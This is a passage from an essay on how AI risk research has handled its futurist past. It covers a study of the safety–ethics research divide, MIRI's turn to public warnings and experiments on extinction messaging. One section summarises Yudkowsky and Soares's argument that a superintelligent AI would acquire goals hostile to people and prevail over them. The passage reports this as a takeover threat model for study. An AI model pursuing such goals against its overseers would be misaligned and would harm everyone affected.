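Many of the people who object most to the field's futurist past are AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and unfair decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 matched keywords from both fields.

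They built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of co-authors linked a safety researcher to an ethics researcher within five steps for 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random.

The most prolific 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people and would collapse if they left. But the same authors still lay on 52.9% of the routes when the labels were shuffled, so their position mostly reflects how much they publish. About half of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields, so the two camps look less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. The study excludes preprints and journals, and people can read one another's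 work without writing a paper together.

The divide shows that mainstream acceptance did not bring acceptance from the most closely related fields. Suspicion of futurism may be one reason. The groups also use different methods, which a change of name would not alter. In *Whose Safety?*, 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements and about 1% study people, compared with 69% and 11% of the ethics papers.

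### MIRI's return to blunt warnings

MIRI gave up its distance from futurism, and so tested how much that distance mattered. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* explains that the organisation began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021 because it thought the work was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, apparently as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In 2023 MIRI turned to public communication and policy.

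MIRI (2024) then said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, to "hoard status and credibility points" and not to spend any on being weird. MIRI rejected this advice, arguing that many organisations were already taking the cautious approach, that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that a diluted message could not lead to measures as drastic as it wanted. It accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it for a while.

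The strategy also shows that MIRI had kept its futurist hopes. MIRI wrote in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human machines would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. It added that many people at other organisations agreed in private but said something milder in public. If that is true, some of the field's distance from futurism was presentation. However, MIRI named nobody and had an interest in making its own candour look unusual.

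In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose or inspect the goals that result. They say a superintelligent machine would almost certainly end up with goals that leave no room for people, and would win any conflict over resources. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

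The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, although on the distancing explanation a book like this should have returned its authors to the fringe. Bart Selman, whose panel had wanted to reassure the public sixteen years earlier, called it "essential reading" for policymakers and researchers. Bruce Schneier, a leading computer security expert, also praised it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI would cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these don't show what most scientists or generals thought, but few such people would have publicly endorsed the Singularity Institute in 2005.

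Reviewers were divided. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, repeating the old charge of cultishness. Others disputed its reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and its premises not fully explained, although her magazine is sympathetic to effective altruism. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, under the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus thus treated the questions as legitimate subjects for discussion, which the AAAI panel had not done.

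The book did no visible harm to the wider field either. In 2026 safety made up 8.3% of papers at two of the three machine learning conferences, with the third not counted. But MIRI could be blunt without much risk partly because others had stayed respectable, and its warnings may have made them look moderate. The episode shows that one organisation could stop keeping its distance from futurism in 2025 without being shut out, but not what would have happened if everyone had done so in 2005.

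### How audiences respond to talk of extinction

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other events at the time. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

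Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

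Critics often say that existential risk research distracts from present harms. This finding is fairly good evidence against that claim with respect to public opinion, but it does not show how governments or funders divide their attention.

Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction fails to make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience they can relate to a machine takeover. The two results are compatible, since a message can change people's beliefs without changing their behaviour, as the 27-country experiment on climate consensus also found.

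Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect on newcomers than on experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Soares co-wrote the study, the audience chose to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Ten experts are also too few to support conclusions about experts in general.

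None of these experiments tested the effect of distance from futurism, because none varied how futurist the message sounded. In a better experiment, researchers would send AI scientists two versions of the same technical argument, one that credits transhumanists and uses their vocabulary and one that does not, and ask whether the work deserves funding.

### Four fields compared

Comparison with other fields is the remaining way to judge what distancing can do.

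| | AI risk research | SETI | Astrobiology | Climate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of stigma | Transhumanism and science fiction | UFOs and science fiction | No known example of its subject | Charges of exaggeration, many from industry |
| What researchers gave up | "Singularity", "Friendly AI" and, in many research agendas, extinction | The name "SETI" in dealings with NASA | Intelligent life | Some extreme estimates they could not model |
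| Evidence available | Tests on current AI, and incidents | No signal, but limits on how common some transmitters are | No alien life, but microbes and planets to study | Physical theory and long measurements |
| Main funder | Donors close to effective altruism | NASA until 1993, then private donors | NASA | Governments |
| Outcome | Many papers and official bodies, few binding rules | Eleven NASA grants in 31 years | Steady public funding | Scientific consensus, but reversible policy |

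SETI researchers changed their programme's name more than once, but Congress still cancelled it, so distancing does not guarantee acceptance. Astrobiologists won steady funding without finding any alien life, so a field can do without direct proof if a funder has its own use for the work. Climate scientists had far better evidence than the other three fields, but the American government still repealed the finding behind its rules for car emissions.

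Four cases cannot show how much distancing contributed to acceptance where it was present. Five factors (distancing, progress, eminent supporters, money and incidents) can each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and four fields can cover at most four of them. The cases are also not independent. SETI and astrobiology shared an agency and some of the same people, and governments modelled the advisory panel of the AI safety report on the IPCC. Climate science can show what evidence and consensus achieve, but it cannot show the effect of distancing because it had no futurist past.

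All four fields also survived long enough for people to write their histories. A field that disappeared despite changing its name and dropping its strangest ideas would be just as informative, but nobody is likely to pick it for a comparison. Cryonics, which never lost its reputation as a scam, comes close to being such a case. A fairer test would choose cases by a rule, such as every speculative field whose researchers applied for National Science Foundation funding in a given decade, and then check whether the fields that distanced themselves from futurism did better than the rest.
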